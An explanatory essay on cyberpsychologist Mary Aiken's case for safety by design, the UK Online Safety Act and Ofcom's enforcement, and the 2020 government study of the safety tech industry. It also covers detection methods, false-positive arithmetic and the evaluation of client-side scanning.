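# Mary Aiken on safety by design and the safety tech industry

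## Mary Aiken, online harm and the terms of the debate

Mary Aiken is an Irish cyberpsychologist who studies how digital technology affects people's minds and behaviour. She argues that companies should build online products that do not harm their users, and that responsibility for failures must fall on companies, not only on parents and schools. She also promotes "safety tech", the industry that sells products to protect people online. She advised the 2020 UK government study that first measured this industry as a sector, and she works with Paladin Capital Group, a US investment firm. Promoting safety tech is different from asking companies to make their own products safe, and an important question is how far the first helps achieve the second.

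### From marketing to cyberpsychology

Aiken came to the subject from business. In *Cybersecurity does not protect what it is to be human online*, an interview for the British Psychological Society, she told Rhodes (2021) that in the mid-1990s she had worked on consumer behavioural profiling for a US marketing and advertising company. A colleague was developing one of the first chatbots, and digital marketing was just appearing. She said her training in psychology had not equipped her to understand what these technologies might do to people. In the late 1990s she came across the work of John Suler, a founder of cyberpsychology. She resigned and took a master's degree in the subject, then a doctorate in forensic cyberpsychology, which deals with criminal, deviant and abnormal behaviour online.

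Aiken now wants to restrict a trade similar to the one she left. In May 2026, *Beyond the ban* (Aiken and Davidson, 2026) proposed limits on behavioural profiling and targeted advertising for users aged 13 to 15. Julia Davidson, a criminologist at the University of East London, often writes with Aiken.

Mary Aiken's policy work began in Ireland, before most of the online harm laws that now matter. The page *Academic Publications, PROCEEDINGS, reports, Books, Chapters & Articles* on her website lists her as one of seven people who wrote the Internet Content Governance Advisory Group's 2014 report to the Irish communications department. In 2016 she published *The Cyber Effect*, a book for general readers about how technology affects human behaviour, which The Times named a book of the year. By then her work had also inspired an American television drama, *CSI: Cyber*, on which she was a producer.

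As of 2026, Aiken holds two professorships. She is Professor of Forensic Cyberpsychology at the University of East London. She signed the May 2026 article with that title, and the university's *Our ICC researchers*, a page from its research institute, still listed her in September. She has also chaired the cyberpsychology department at Capitol Technology University, near Washington, since 2021, and the June 2026 version of that university's *Dr. Mary Aiken* confirms the post. Her fellowship at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, has probably lapsed. Both universities describe her as a fellow, but Paladin Capital Group's *Mary Aiken, PhD*, which is more recent, calls her a former fellow.

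### Content, contact and conduct

Online harms are the damage people suffer from harmful content, contact with others online, or their own conduct there. Aiken used the categories of content, contact and conduct in the Rhodes interview, and the UK government uses them too.

Content is what a user sees. Aiken and Davidson mention self-harm material and eating disorder communities, which a recommendation algorithm may show to a teenager who never searched for them. Contact is what other people do to the user, such as when an adult befriends a child online in order to abuse that child later, which police and regulators call grooming. Conduct is the user's own behaviour, such as when a child takes an indecent picture of themselves and sends it to someone. Aiken wrote a paper on such cases for law enforcement in 2015.

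The headings overlap. A stranger (contact) may persuade a child to send a picture (conduct), which then circulates among people the child has never met (content). The headings also do not rank one harm above another. Aiken was part of a University of East London team that studied the protection of minors on video-sharing sites for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The team found no consensus in the literature about risks and harms, and found that correlation was hard to tell from causation. It concluded, as Aiken told Rhodes, that a hierarchy or taxonomy of harms was neither feasible nor useful, and it mapped benefits and risks together instead. This is inconvenient for anybody selling protection, because a buyer will struggle to say how much harm a product has prevented if researchers cannot agree on how to compare harms.

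Aiken distinguishes online safety from cybersecurity, which protects data, networks and systems. "Your data is never going to suffer from low self-esteem," she told Rhodes. A company can keep passwords secure while strangers torment children on its service.

### Three ways to deal with a stranger's message

Companies can respond to such harms at different times. Content moderation means using people, software or both to find and act on harmful posts or behaviour on a service, usually after posting. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the social network X gave the regulator its first quarterly account of how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. This kind of process starts only after someone has seen a post and reported it.

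Safety by design means anticipating harm and building protection into a product before release, including in its default settings and recommendation system. The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then responsible for online safety, described it as a preventative approach in which a company considers users' safety throughout development rather than waiting for harm to occur. The legal scholar Lorna Woods sets out the department's principles in *Safety by Design*, an explainer for the Online Safety Act Network, which supports civil society groups working on the law. Under these principles, for instance, platforms should not leave users to manage their own safety and should set children's safety and privacy settings high by default.

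Woods traces the idea to "privacy by design", an older approach under which engineers build privacy into a system rather than adding it afterwards. From this comparison she concludes that a company that only gives users tools to protect themselves has not designed for safety, because the burden still rests on the user. She also argues that moderation struggles without better design. If a service ranks sensational posts highly and pays people for attracting attention, it encourages the material that its moderators must then remove. She still expects companies to need after-the-fact measures for problems they cannot design out.

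Safety tech is the commercial category of products and services sold to protect people, rather than data or systems, from harm online. The government's definition covers any technology that makes online experiences safer and protects users from harmful content, contact or conduct. Woods notes that safety tech can overlap with safety by design but also includes third-party products that were not part of the original service. She suspects that such products may share a weakness of privacy tools, which tend to address a single problem and, when aimed at users, may relieve the developer of responsibility.

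A single case makes the differences plainer. Suppose an adult sends a message to a 13-year-old whom he does not know.

If the service relies on moderation, the message reaches the child, who has to recognise that something is wrong and report it. A moderator then reads the exchange, closes the adult's account and perhaps alerts the police. But a child who feels flattered or frightened may never report anything.

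A default setting can stop an adult stranger's message before a child sees it. In May 2026 Snap, the owner of Snapchat, agreed to block adult strangers from contacting children in the UK by default, and to stop encouraging children to add people they do not know. Ofcom (2026) announced the change after pressing six large services for better protection against grooming. The default works only if Snap knows which users are children, so Snap also promised age assurance for everyone in the UK. Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, and an adult whom it mistakes for a fifteen-year-old would still be able to contact children.

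Meta told Ofcom that it plans to use AI to detect likely sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers in Instagram's direct messages, and to report the offending accounts to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Ofcom describes this as Meta's own plan and does not say that Meta is buying the software. A smaller company might buy a similar detector from a specialist supplier, which would be safety tech in the ordinary sense. With such a tool, the child does not have to make a report, but the tool acts only after a conversation has begun, and it has to examine private messages.

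In practice the approaches depend on each other. Snap's default is safety by design, but it relies on age checks, which a company can buy from outside. A detector that finds a suspicious conversation may pass it to a human moderator. Buying safety tech therefore does not show whether a company has designed its product safely. That depends on what the tool does, when it acts, and whether the company has left the original hazard in place. Ofcom said explicitly that it had not assessed the effect of the May 2026 promises or the companies' compliance with the law.

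### Safety by design becomes law, more or less

Australia gave the idea its name in public policy. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, launched a Safety by Design initiative in 2018. Julie Inman Grant, who held the office, explained why in an interview with Samarthya-Howard (2024), *We have to do a better job of putting the burden back*. She had tried and failed to bring safety by design to Microsoft in 2010. As commissioner, she ran complaints schemes for people whom the platforms had failed, and she said the schemes had a 90% success rate in removing cyberbullying of children. But they dealt with harm already done. She wanted companies to "embed safety protections up front", which she said the legislation did not provide for. The initiative rests on three principles: the provider's responsibility, the user's empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability.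 Woods observes that these extend beyond design to risk management and public reporting.

In Britain, DCMS published its Online Harms White Paper, a statement of the laws it intended to propose, in 2019. The paper proposed a legal duty of care for online companies and a regulator to enforce it. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge at the time, later recalled the paper's origins before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act 2023* after four years of argument.

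Under section 1(3) of the Act, the duties placed on companies "seek to secure (among other things)" that services are "safe by design", that children get a higher standard of protection than adults, and that users' free expression and privacy are protected. Safe design is therefore one aim of the duties, not a separate duty, and the Act does not define it. Ministers added the section in 2023 under pressure from several parties, and Lord Parkinson, who took the bill through the Lords, told peers that it introduced no new concepts. Woods accepts that section 1(3) does not widen the duties but argues that it supplies a benchmark for judging how well companies perform them. That is a sensible reading of a purpose clause, but it means that the words have force only through some other part of the Act.

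Dawes (2026) put it more strongly in *Remarks by Melanie Dawes, Ofcom Chief Executive, at the NSPCC*, a speech to the children's charity on 12 March: "Safety by design is not optional. It is the law." She also demanded that companies assess the risks of significant updates before releasing them.

Ofcom's enforcement has relied on specific duties. A week after the speech it fined the message board 4chan £450,000 over its lack of highly effective age checks, according to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act*. In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, the provider of Pornhub, under the duties to keep children away from pornography. Neither case is based on a general failure to design a safe service. In May Ofcom told ministers that current online safety law does not explicitly require companies to keep under-age children off their platforms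 with robust age checks, and that it would need a clearer legal basis to force them to do so, which means it evidently did not think section 1(3) was enough.

Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways for companies to meet their duties, do cover design. From June 2025 Ofcom consulted on further measures to make services safer by design (*Online Safety*, 2025), and in November 2026 it announced tougher rules on child sexual abuse material (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). The LBC column *Ofcom won't set safety standards for future social media* (2026) criticises the codes as limited to dealing with harm after it has occurred. That is overstated, because the contact defaults that Snap accepted come from the same codes. The broader frustration is easier to understand, given that Ofcom found in May 2026 that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds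 had encountered harmful content within four weeks, little changed since the children's duties took effect in July 2025.

Campaigners have therefore written their own code. 5Rights Foundation's *Safety by Design Code of Practice* acknowledges broad agreement on the principle but "less clarity around the specific measures platforms must adopt". Walsh (2026), who directs the Online Safety Act Network, one of the groups that produced the code, argues in *The New UK Prime Minister Inherits a Social Media Ban* that Ofcom could adopt it at once under the existing Act. Yet the same groups also ask the government to amend the Act to define safety by design, according to End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design*. This second request suggests that they are not entirely confident the present wording is sufficient.

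Others think the Act already reaches too far. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, records complaints that it encourages companies to remove too much lawful speech, burdens small low-risk forums and intrudes on privacy. Ofcom attributes its pace to its legal duties to consult, gather evidence and respect human rights. The government plans to ban under-16s from social media. Aiken and Davidson think the more important question is how companies design their platforms and what those platforms may do to younger users.

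### Aiken's advisory roles

- **2012:** member of INTERPOL's Specialists Group for Crimes against Children, according to Capitol Technology University.
- **2013:** co-leader of a White House research team on technology-facilitated human trafficking.
- **2014:** member of Ireland's Internet Content Governance Advisory Group.
- **By 2019:** academic adviser on psychology to Europol's European Cybercrime Centre, as in Standard Chartered's *More about Dr Mary Aiken* (2019).
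- **2020:** co-author of the DCMS study of the UK safety tech sector.
- **2021:** researcher for Ofcom on the protection of minors, and adviser to the UK Online Safety Data Initiative.
- **By June 2021:** adviser to Paladin, in the words of Paladin Capital Group (2021).
- **By April 2025:** member of Paladin's Strategic Advisory Group, in an earlier version of Paladin Capital Group's *Mary Aiken, PhD*.
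- **2026:** Paladin's "Chief Scientist Safety Tech", and member of INTERPOL's Global Cybercrime Expert Group and Europol's Advisory Group on Research & Development, according to Paladin Capital Group.

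## The case for designing harm out of online products

Aiken made her case most fully on 16 October 2019, before the justice committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The committee was studying online harassment and also heard from two lawyers. Ronan Lupton, a barrister, also represented the telecommunications industry but told members he was not speaking for it. T.J. McIntyre chaired the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. When a member asked whether the Oireachtas should pass more laws on the subject, all three said yes, but the transcript, *Online Harassment and Harmful Communications* (2019), shows how differently they understood the task.

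### From unequal users to responsible companies

Aiken's starting point is that the internet's designers assumed all users are equal, when in fact some are more vulnerable than others, particularly children. She made this point to the committee and repeated it almost word for word three months later in *As Ireland is a hub for tech companies, we should be leading*, on an Irish news site. Jim O'Callaghan, a committee member, asked her why somebody should not be able to abuse him online. She answered that he was a resilient adult and a public figure, whereas a child, an elderly person or somebody with a mental health condition might not be resilient.

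Aiken also criticized technology companies' business model, accusing them of "designing intelligent algorithms to promote extreme content" and of making money from children's attention. On her way to the hearing, she had passed a branch of Eason, an Irish bookseller, and seen no glossy magazines about self-harm or anorexia beside the comics. She said children had free access to such material online. She compared the industry to tobacco companies and opioid sellers.

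Her opening statement cited no study of how recommendation algorithms behave, but journalists later supplied some evidence. A reporter for *Prime Time*, an Irish current affairs programme, opened several accounts as a 13-year-old, and self-harm content appeared within 40 minutes. Aiken discussed the result on RTÉ radio in April 2024 (*Child protection on social media with Professor Mary Aiken on Drivetime*). The presenter objected that the accounts were fake and that no actual child had come to harm. Aiken replied that this did not matter. She was half right, because the accounts show what a service will recommend to somebody who claims to be 13, which is what a designer needs to know. But they don't show how many real teenagers see the same material, what it does to them, or whether the company wanted this result or merely failed to prevent it.

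Aiken also argues that harms are connected, so laws that address one at a time will fail. She gave the examples of bullying, self-esteem and self-harm, and of sexual images that teenagers share and the harassment, coercion and extortion that can follow. She praised the UK for considering such harms together. That is a good way to draft laws, but the connections do not show that narrow laws fail. McIntyre pointed out that victims of intimate-image abuse could already appeal to Ireland's Data Protection Commission if a company would not take the pictures down. That remedy is useful even if it does nothing about bullying.

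Aiken thinks it is unreasonable to expect schools and families to manage a hazard that companies create. "Teachers are being left to paddle their own canoe in cyberspace," she told Powell (2016) in *TES talks to ... Mary Aiken*, an interview for a British teachers' magazine. She declined to offer teachers tips and suggested that they form a lobby group. In 2024 she used the same metaphor for parents and advised them to campaign for regulation rather than confiscate phones.

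She has nonetheless worked to give parents more say. In 2018 she and Barry O'Sullivan, an artificial intelligence researcher, campaigned successfully to set Ireland's digital age of consent at 16 rather than 13. A social media company needs a parent's agreement to process the data of a child below that age. She objects to leaving parents with a job they cannot do alone.

Lupton wanted more education about the internet in schools and homes. Aiken replied that Ireland had tried education and awareness for 20 years without success. For driving and under-age drinking, she said, education works in tandem with law. After she spoke to the Oireachtas media committee in February 2022, the Irish Examiner's *Ireland urged to seize 'seatbelt moment' and regulate against online harm* made a similar comparison with seatbelts. It credits the comparison to "experts", and it may not be Aiken's. Her opening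 statement does not mention seatbelts (Oireachtas, 2022).

The last premise is that self-regulation has failed. *Targeting public figures online 'should be hate crime'* (McCurry, 2022) quotes Aiken as telling the 2022 hearing, "We have seen social media platforms self-regulating for far too long." Her 2020 article recounts how Irish ministers had proposed a digital safety commissioner, dropped the idea and revived it. They had also set up an advisory council on online safety and invited Facebook and Google to sit on it, which she considered a glaring conflict of interest. This history mostly shows government delay and is weaker evidence of how well the companies regulated themselves. But Lupton, who was not hostile to the industry, also thought self-regulation had not worked as it should and needed robust laws behind it.

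Aiken concludes that the law must make companies responsible for harm and that an independent statutory body must oversee them. Her conclusion follows reasonably well, but it leaves open what a responsible company should do.

### Redesign, or a better clean-up?

Aiken (2019) made her plainest statement about design in *Life in Cyberspace*, an essay for the European Investment Bank: "Our biggest problems with technology usually come down to design." She continued that people should redesign the parts of cyberspace that do not function. She then wondered how different the internet would be if more women had helped to design it. That question concerns who designs the internet and does not identify a feature to change.

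Aiken was more specific at the 2019 hearing, where she asked whether policymakers should recommend a cap on the number of connections teenagers have on social media. She said social media companies assume that more connections are better, so a child may have 1,000 or 2,000 of them. She cited Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 relationships before suffering social stress and exhaustion.

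A cap on contacts would be safety by design in the strict sense, but it is also a guess. Nobody at the hearing offered evidence that it would reduce bullying. A teenager with 1,000 contacts may never speak to most of them, in which case Dunbar's number has little bearing on the list.

Most of Aiken's other technical proposals are for tools that would detect harm once it has begun. In 2016 she hoped to design an algorithm that would, with parental consent, check a child's messages for the direction and frequency of hostile words, then alert the child and the parent. In 2022 she recommended technology that could "automatically detect and disrupt" false or harmful narratives. She told Rhodes that the UK Online Safety Data Initiative, which she advised, aimed to help companies build tools to "identify and remove harmful content online".

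In the 2019 essay, Aiken objected that companies employ young people from developing countries as content moderators, or "human filters", and that the work traumatises them. She wanted machine intelligence to do it instead.

The essay's environmental comparison is similarly ambiguous. Aiken proposed that technology companies adopt the precautionary principle, under which industry bears the burden of protecting the environment. Her example was oil companies that the public and governments have forced to clean up their spills. But precaution means preventing a spill, even before anyone is certain of the damage. Making the polluter clean up afterwards is a different principle and is more like moderation.

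The largest social media company in Ireland had about 2.5 million users there. Aiken said at the hearing that if only 0.1% of them decided over a weekend to report harassment, 2,500 people would turn up at police stations on Monday morning. She concluded that the police needed machine intelligence to collect evidence and prepare prosecutions, and she acknowledged that this "brings us into the area of surveillance". Her example could also support a strong argument for prevention, since it suggests that companies have to stop harassment earlier.

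Aiken contrasts design with moderation far less sharply than Woods does, and readers who think she opposes the two are reading much of that contrast into her work. Her 2026 proposal with Davidson to restrict the profiling of younger teenagers comes closer to drawing it, because it would change what a platform may do before any harmful post appears.

### Protecting people as a separate business

Aiken extends her argument from responsible companies to a safety tech industry by distinguishing online safety from cybersecurity. She told Rhodes that people should be just as "psychologically robust, resilient, secure and safe" as the networks they use, and she saw this as an opportunity for cyberpsychologists. In 2022 she urged the Oireachtas to commission research on an Irish safety tech sector and to develop one.

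The distinction between harm to systems and harm to people is sound, but the two can overlap. A stranger who breaks into a child's account has breached a system and may also terrify the child. Aiken complains in her own essay that manufacturers do not always build security into connected devices by default, and that this leaves users with a false sense of protection.

A larger gap in the cybersecurity comparison is that people may need protection without needing a separate industry to provide it. A social network controls its own default settings and decides how to rank posts, and an outside supplier can change neither without the network's agreement. A supplier may well build a better detector than a small company could build for itself, which is a good reason to buy one, but that reason concerns cost and expertise and does not follow from the comparison.

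The essay's biographical note also lists Aiken as a strategic adviser to a European cyber fund belonging to the investment firm Paladin, so her connection with the firm predates both the 2019 hearing and the 2020 government study.

### Police, publishers and the word "harmful"

McIntyre's main objection concerned priorities. He told Oireachtas committees in both 2013 and 2019 that the police needed more resources. The national cybercrime bureau had kept between 20 and 30 officers for a decade, while a growing number of ordinary investigations involved a phone or laptop. Its head had said that the police needed 120 people for this work. Some prosecutions over child abuse images had waited up to six years for a forensic examination, which led courts to dismiss cases or suspend sentences. When a family suffered racist abuse online after appearing in a supermarket advertisement, the police told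 them it was a civil matter and opened an investigation only after the case became public.

These points count against treating new legislation as a substitute for enforcement, but not against safety by design. Aiken agreed that the police needed resources and doubted that 120 people could cope with the volume. A better reply would have been that police deal with crimes, while much of what worries her may break no law.

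McIntyre thought legislation was largely the wrong tool for speech that is lawful but toxic. Companies tolerate it because they profit from the engagement, he said, so the public should press advertisers to leave, as campaigners had done with British tabloids. He shared Aiken's view of the profit motive but rejected much of her remedy. His remedy has a weakness where children are concerned, because few of an advertiser's customers will ever see what an algorithm recommends to a particular 13-year-old, whereas they can all see a newspaper's front page.

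McIntyre's argument about definitions was stronger. Ireland's Law Reform Commission had proposed that companies adopt codes prohibiting "harmful content", and it had given examples without defining the term. McIntyre said the European Convention on Human Rights requires that people be able to predict which speech a restriction covers. Courts in Canada and the United States had struck down laws against online bullying because they were too vague. He also asked whether people whose posts a company removed would be notified, have a chance to respond and be able to appeal to a court.

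These objections apply most directly to the removal of speech, so it is legally easier to design out harmful contact than harmful content. A default setting can stop adult strangers from messaging children without anyone having to decide whether a given message is harmful. A rule that an algorithm must not recommend harmful videos requires someone to decide which videos are harmful, so McIntyre's problem applies fully to it.

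Aiken had told the committee that legislators should decide whether social media companies are publishers or broadcasters. She compared the companies to a radio station that leaves its door open and broadcasts whatever any passer-by says. Lupton warned the committee against declaring hosts to be publishers. Under European law at the time, a company that hosted other people's material had a defence against liability if it did not know the material was unlawful and removed it once it did. States could not require general monitoring, but they could impose duties of care. Lupton said that treating hosts as publishers would conflict with this framework and seriously affect online commerce and conversation.

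This seriously weakens the radio comparison but barely affects the case for safety by design. A company treated as a publisher is responsible for every post, so it has every reason to screen posts and remove anything doubtful. A duty of care can instead apply to the system's recommendations, its default settings and its rules on who can contact whom. Lupton suggested such a duty as a possible middle way, though he admitted that it would be hard to make it suit both Facebook and a new business that can't afford moderators.

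### Choosing what to design out

A company that accepts all of this still has to decide what to change first. The team Aiken co-led for Ofcom rejected any hierarchy or taxonomy of harms, so its research offers no ranking to guide that choice. Aiken told Rhodes that individual differences and other mediating factors added to the difficulty of establishing causation.

Six months after that interview, she recommended that Ireland create a taxonomy of online harms, and she referred the Oireachtas to the same Ofcom research for its classification of risks. The two positions are compatible if she meant that researchers can sort harms into kinds but cannot rank them by size. Sorting helps with automated detection because, as she told the committee, software needs a classifier, which in turn needs a taxonomy, but a company cannot use it to determine which harm matters most.

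A company with enough staff this year to redesign either its friend suggestions or its video recommendations would want to know which does more damage, but according to the review, nobody can compare the two on a single scale. Suppose, too, that unhappy teenagers watch more distressing videos. The videos may be making them unhappy, they may seek out such videos because they are already unhappy, or trouble at home may explain both. In the last two cases, a new recommendation system might achieve less than its designers hope.

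It makes sense to start with features that can lead directly to harm and have little value to the child, such as one that lets adult strangers message a 13-year-old. Recommendation systems are harder to judge, because the same system may lead one teenager to self-harm material and another to people who can help. The Ofcom team's map of benefits and risks suits these decisions better than a ranking of harms would.

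In the 2019 essay, Aiken accepted the need for evidence-based studies but asked "how long can we wait?", since children are growing up in the meantime and technology changes faster than a research project of three to five years. That is a good reason to try changes that are cheap and easy to reverse, but a less persuasive one for expensive purchases or permanent rules.

### Chatbots and products that are already "safe"

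The same dispute has now reached AI chatbots. Ireland's media regulator prepared to tell a parliamentary committee that AI "was not designed for children" and does not use safety by design, according to the Irish Examiner's *Warnings over AI risks to children*. In *AI seriously endangers children's mental health*, Cooney, who heads the Irish charity CyberSafeKids, estimated that Meta's decision to put its AI assistant into WhatsApp affected about three million people in Ireland, including 300,000 children under 16. Meta claimed to have built in safety checks, but it gave parents no warning and users no way to opt out, which is the choice a worried parent would want first.

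In the United States, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends laws that target design features rather than content, a clearer choice than Aiken made in 2019. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, puts more weight on parents and supports giving them controls over time limits, privacy settings, rewards and notifications. But ITIF accepts that some features, such as loot boxes and daily login rewards, exploit children's inability to recognize manipulation. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should have to act. ITIF wants platforms to encourage parents to use the controls, which suggests that parents can't be relied on to find them. Protective defaults work even for children whose parents never open the settings.

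Noeline Blackwell of the Children's Rights Alliance has proposed such a default for social media. The Irish Examiner's *Irish experts warn AI algorithms are pushing toxic, violent and sexual content* reports her call for companies to switch off recommendation algorithms unless users choose them. A company could test this fairly easily by giving a random half of its new teenage accounts a feed without recommendations, then comparing how much self-harm material reached each group and how many users turned the recommendations back on. Such a trial would measure exposure well, but researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for much longer to learn as much about their mental health. The Virginia report similarly recommends that legislators review the law's effects after it comes into force.

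## What safety technology does, as mapped in the 2020 UK study

A company can switch off its recommendations itself, as Blackwell suggests, and buy other kinds of protection from safety tech companies. The UK government's *Safer technology, safer users* (2020) was the first attempt to list these companies and sort them by what they do. DCMS commissioned the study from Perspective Economics, a research consultancy, whose director Sam Donaldson led the work. Professors Julia Davidson and Mary Aiken were members of the study team. The report describes their input as advisory, but the University of East London's repository lists them as joint authors with Donaldson.

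### How 326 organisations became 70

The team read more than 80 academic papers and other texts, held four workshops and interviewed 50 people from industry, universities, charities and government. Its first list had 326 organisations. Some came from DCMS and the members of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. The team found others by searching company records with more than 200 terms. It then removed duplicates, charities, universities, dissolved companies, and companies that had no UK registration or whose products did not fit its categories. That left 70 dedicated providers. The team took financial figures from company accounts and used estimates for small firms that do not have to publish full accounts.

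The team classified companies largely by how they described themselves on their websites, so its categories show what was for sale in 2020 but not whether it worked. It also left out the tools that platforms build for themselves, their in-house moderators, and products from large technology companies, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A social network that rebuilt its friend suggestions to keep strangers away from children would not be counted, even if the change protected more children than all 70 companies combined.

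### What goes in and what comes out

The study sorts tools by whether they operate across the whole internet ("system level"), on a platform, on a device or network, or in the "information environment", meaning news and other public claims. The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026), the latest annual update, keeps much the same categories and still excludes platforms' own tools. Both reports place each firm only under the category that fits it best.

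| Category | What the firms sell | Share of 70 firms, 2020 study | Share of 145 firms, 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| User protection | Software for a child's phone or tablet | 19% | 15% |
| Platform level | Detection of harmful posts and behaviour, support for moderators | 16% | 26% |
| System-wide governance | Detection and removal of illegal images | 14% | 11% |
| Professional services | Advice, audits and help with compliance | 14% | 12% |
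| Network filtering | Blocking of websites for schools, homes and businesses | 14% | 10% |
| Age-oriented safety | Age assurance and services designed for children | 14% | 12% |
| Information environment | Fact-checking and detection of disinformation | 9% | 14% |

The best-known technique at system level is hash matching. Software calculates a hash of an image file, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes from images that analysts have already judged illegal. If the hash matches, a platform can block the upload. Cyan Forensics, a company that grew out of Edinburgh Napier University, sold police a way to search a suspect's device for known material within minutes. Some hashes change completely if somebody alters one pixel, but Microsoft built PhotoDNA to recognise a picture after small changes. Hash matching doesn't analyse what a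 picture shows, so it cannot recognise a new abuse image that isn't on the list.

Detecting new harmful material requires a classifier, which developers train on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier scores a message, picture or whole conversation, and if the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a moderator or blocks the item. Crisp, a Leeds company with more than 300 staff, used this method to look for grooming, bullying and terrorist propaganda, among other things. Classifiers can also spare moderators some of the worst images, which partly achieves what Aiken asked for in her 2019 essay.

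Age assurance systems take a face, a document or an official record and return either an age or a yes-or-no answer. Yoti estimated ages from faces. TrustElevate checked a child's age, and who the child's parent was, against authoritative records. The platform then decides how to respond, for example by shutting the user out or switching on a child's settings.

SafeToNet sold a keyboard that ran on the child's own device, analysed what the child typed and filtered harmful messages before the child could send them. According to the company's profile in the study, nobody else could see the text. Network filters sit between the user and the internet. When a user requests a web page, the filter checks the address against a list or analyses the page, then allows or blocks it. More than a third of British schools used filters from the company Smoothwall.

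Disinformation tools label or rate a claim, an article or a website after people or software have compared it with trusted sources. McIntyre's question about who decides what is harmful applies especially to these tools, because much false speech is lawful.

### Two rows out of nine

The "approach" column of the study's full table lists safety by design in two of nine rows, those for age-appropriate design and for protection that users or parents install. The other rows mostly list detection, moderation, removal, blocking or fact-checking. The row for professional services mentions "safety-by-default", but as a benefit of the advice.

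Even two rows may be too many to count as safety by design. A parent who installs SafeToNet's keyboard is adding protection to a phone that has already been sold, and has to know that the product exists. Woods would say that the burden still rests on the user. That leaves age-appropriate design, where the study's main example is SuperAwesome. The company's software removed personal data that advertisements routinely collect from children, and the company also ran a child-safe alternative to the large social networks. The study counts such firms together with sellers of age checks, so it gives no separate share for them. Even if every firm in that category and every firm in user protection counted as a design company, they would make up only a third of the 70.

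The industry that Aiken helped to map mainly supplied better moderation, filtering and age checks. This fits her comment in the University of East London's *UEL academics reveal UK as world leader in safety tech* (2020), where she called the study "an important step forward in the global fight against illegal and harmful content". The industry has since moved further towards moderation, at least by number of firms. In the 2026 update, 79 of the 145 companies sell something at platform level, and professional services is the only category whose short definition mentions safety by design.

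Defenders of the industry can reply that platforms can build these tools in from the start. A games studio that installs a chat filter before launch has anticipated harm and will keep some abuse from reaching players. The study also lists DragonflAI, in a category that covers stopping illegal images before anyone publishes them. Some interviewees wanted phones and tablets to be safe "out of the box", which would make protection the default instead of a product parents have to find.

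This reply is right about timing, and it shows that detection and design are not opposites. But it does not address the hazard itself. If the game matches 12-year-olds with adult strangers, a chat filter does not stop the matching. A social network could buy something from every row of the table and still keep the recommendation system that Aiken complained about in 2019. Age assurance arguably serves the design argument best, because protective defaults such as Snap's depend on it.

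### Ninety correct flags and 9,999 false ones

Detectors can also flag more harmless messages than harmful ones when harm is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service carries a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones.

The detector finds 90 harmful messages, misses ten, and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged messages are harmful, although the seller can truthfully advertise that the product catches 90% of harmful messages and clears 99% of harmless ones. At a minute each, a moderator would need 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to read the day's flagged messages.

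The same detector would do much better on messages that users had already reported. If 100 of 1,000 reported messages were harmful, it would produce 90 correct flags and nine false ones. A buyer therefore needs to know what kind of messages a company tested its detector on, as well as how it scored. The response to a flag also matters, because a moderator can dismiss a false one in a minute, but software that automatically closes accounts or alerts the police would act against thousands of innocent people.

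The 2020 study gives no error rates for any product. Several companies told the researchers they lacked the data to measure their own error rates and wanted supervised access to the Home Office's database of child abuse images to count false positives. One seller of age verification said it wanted to be independently audited.

The government acted on part of this in September 2026, when it published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA is child sexual exploitation and abuse). The standards apply to technology that Ofcom may order a service to use. But Ofcom had advised in May that accreditation should rest on audits, and it rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit can establish how a supplier tested its product, but given the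 arithmetic above, a cautious buyer would want an independent test.

### Scanning private messages

End-to-end encryption creates a different problem for detectors. It scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, which prevents the platform from examining the content. In September 2021 the government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund to look for a solution. DCMS's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund* describes awards of £85,000 to each of five companies, which had five months to build prototypes that could detect child sexual abuse material on encrypted services "while ensuring user privacy is respected".

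The usual method is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encryption. In a prototype the UK government gives as an example, Galaxkey combined its encrypted messaging with Yoti's age estimation and an image analyser, so the app could look for abuse images before encrypting them.

DCMS asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate the prototypes. Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues (2023) describe their work in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* as the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) They consulted the public on their criteria, which included human rights, security, accuracy and a user's ability to challenge a decision. They then judged each prototype from project descriptions,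 progress reports and meetings with the suppliers.

Their main privacy finding, as REPHRAIN summarises it, was that a service cannot guarantee confidentiality if software monitors everything users intend to send privately. Encryption still protects the message in transit, but the software has already inspected it. In slides about the project, Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues said they aimed neither to endorse nor to reject the tools. When Parliament was debating the Online Safety Bill, however, REPHRAIN said in a press statement that the technology was not fit as a solution.

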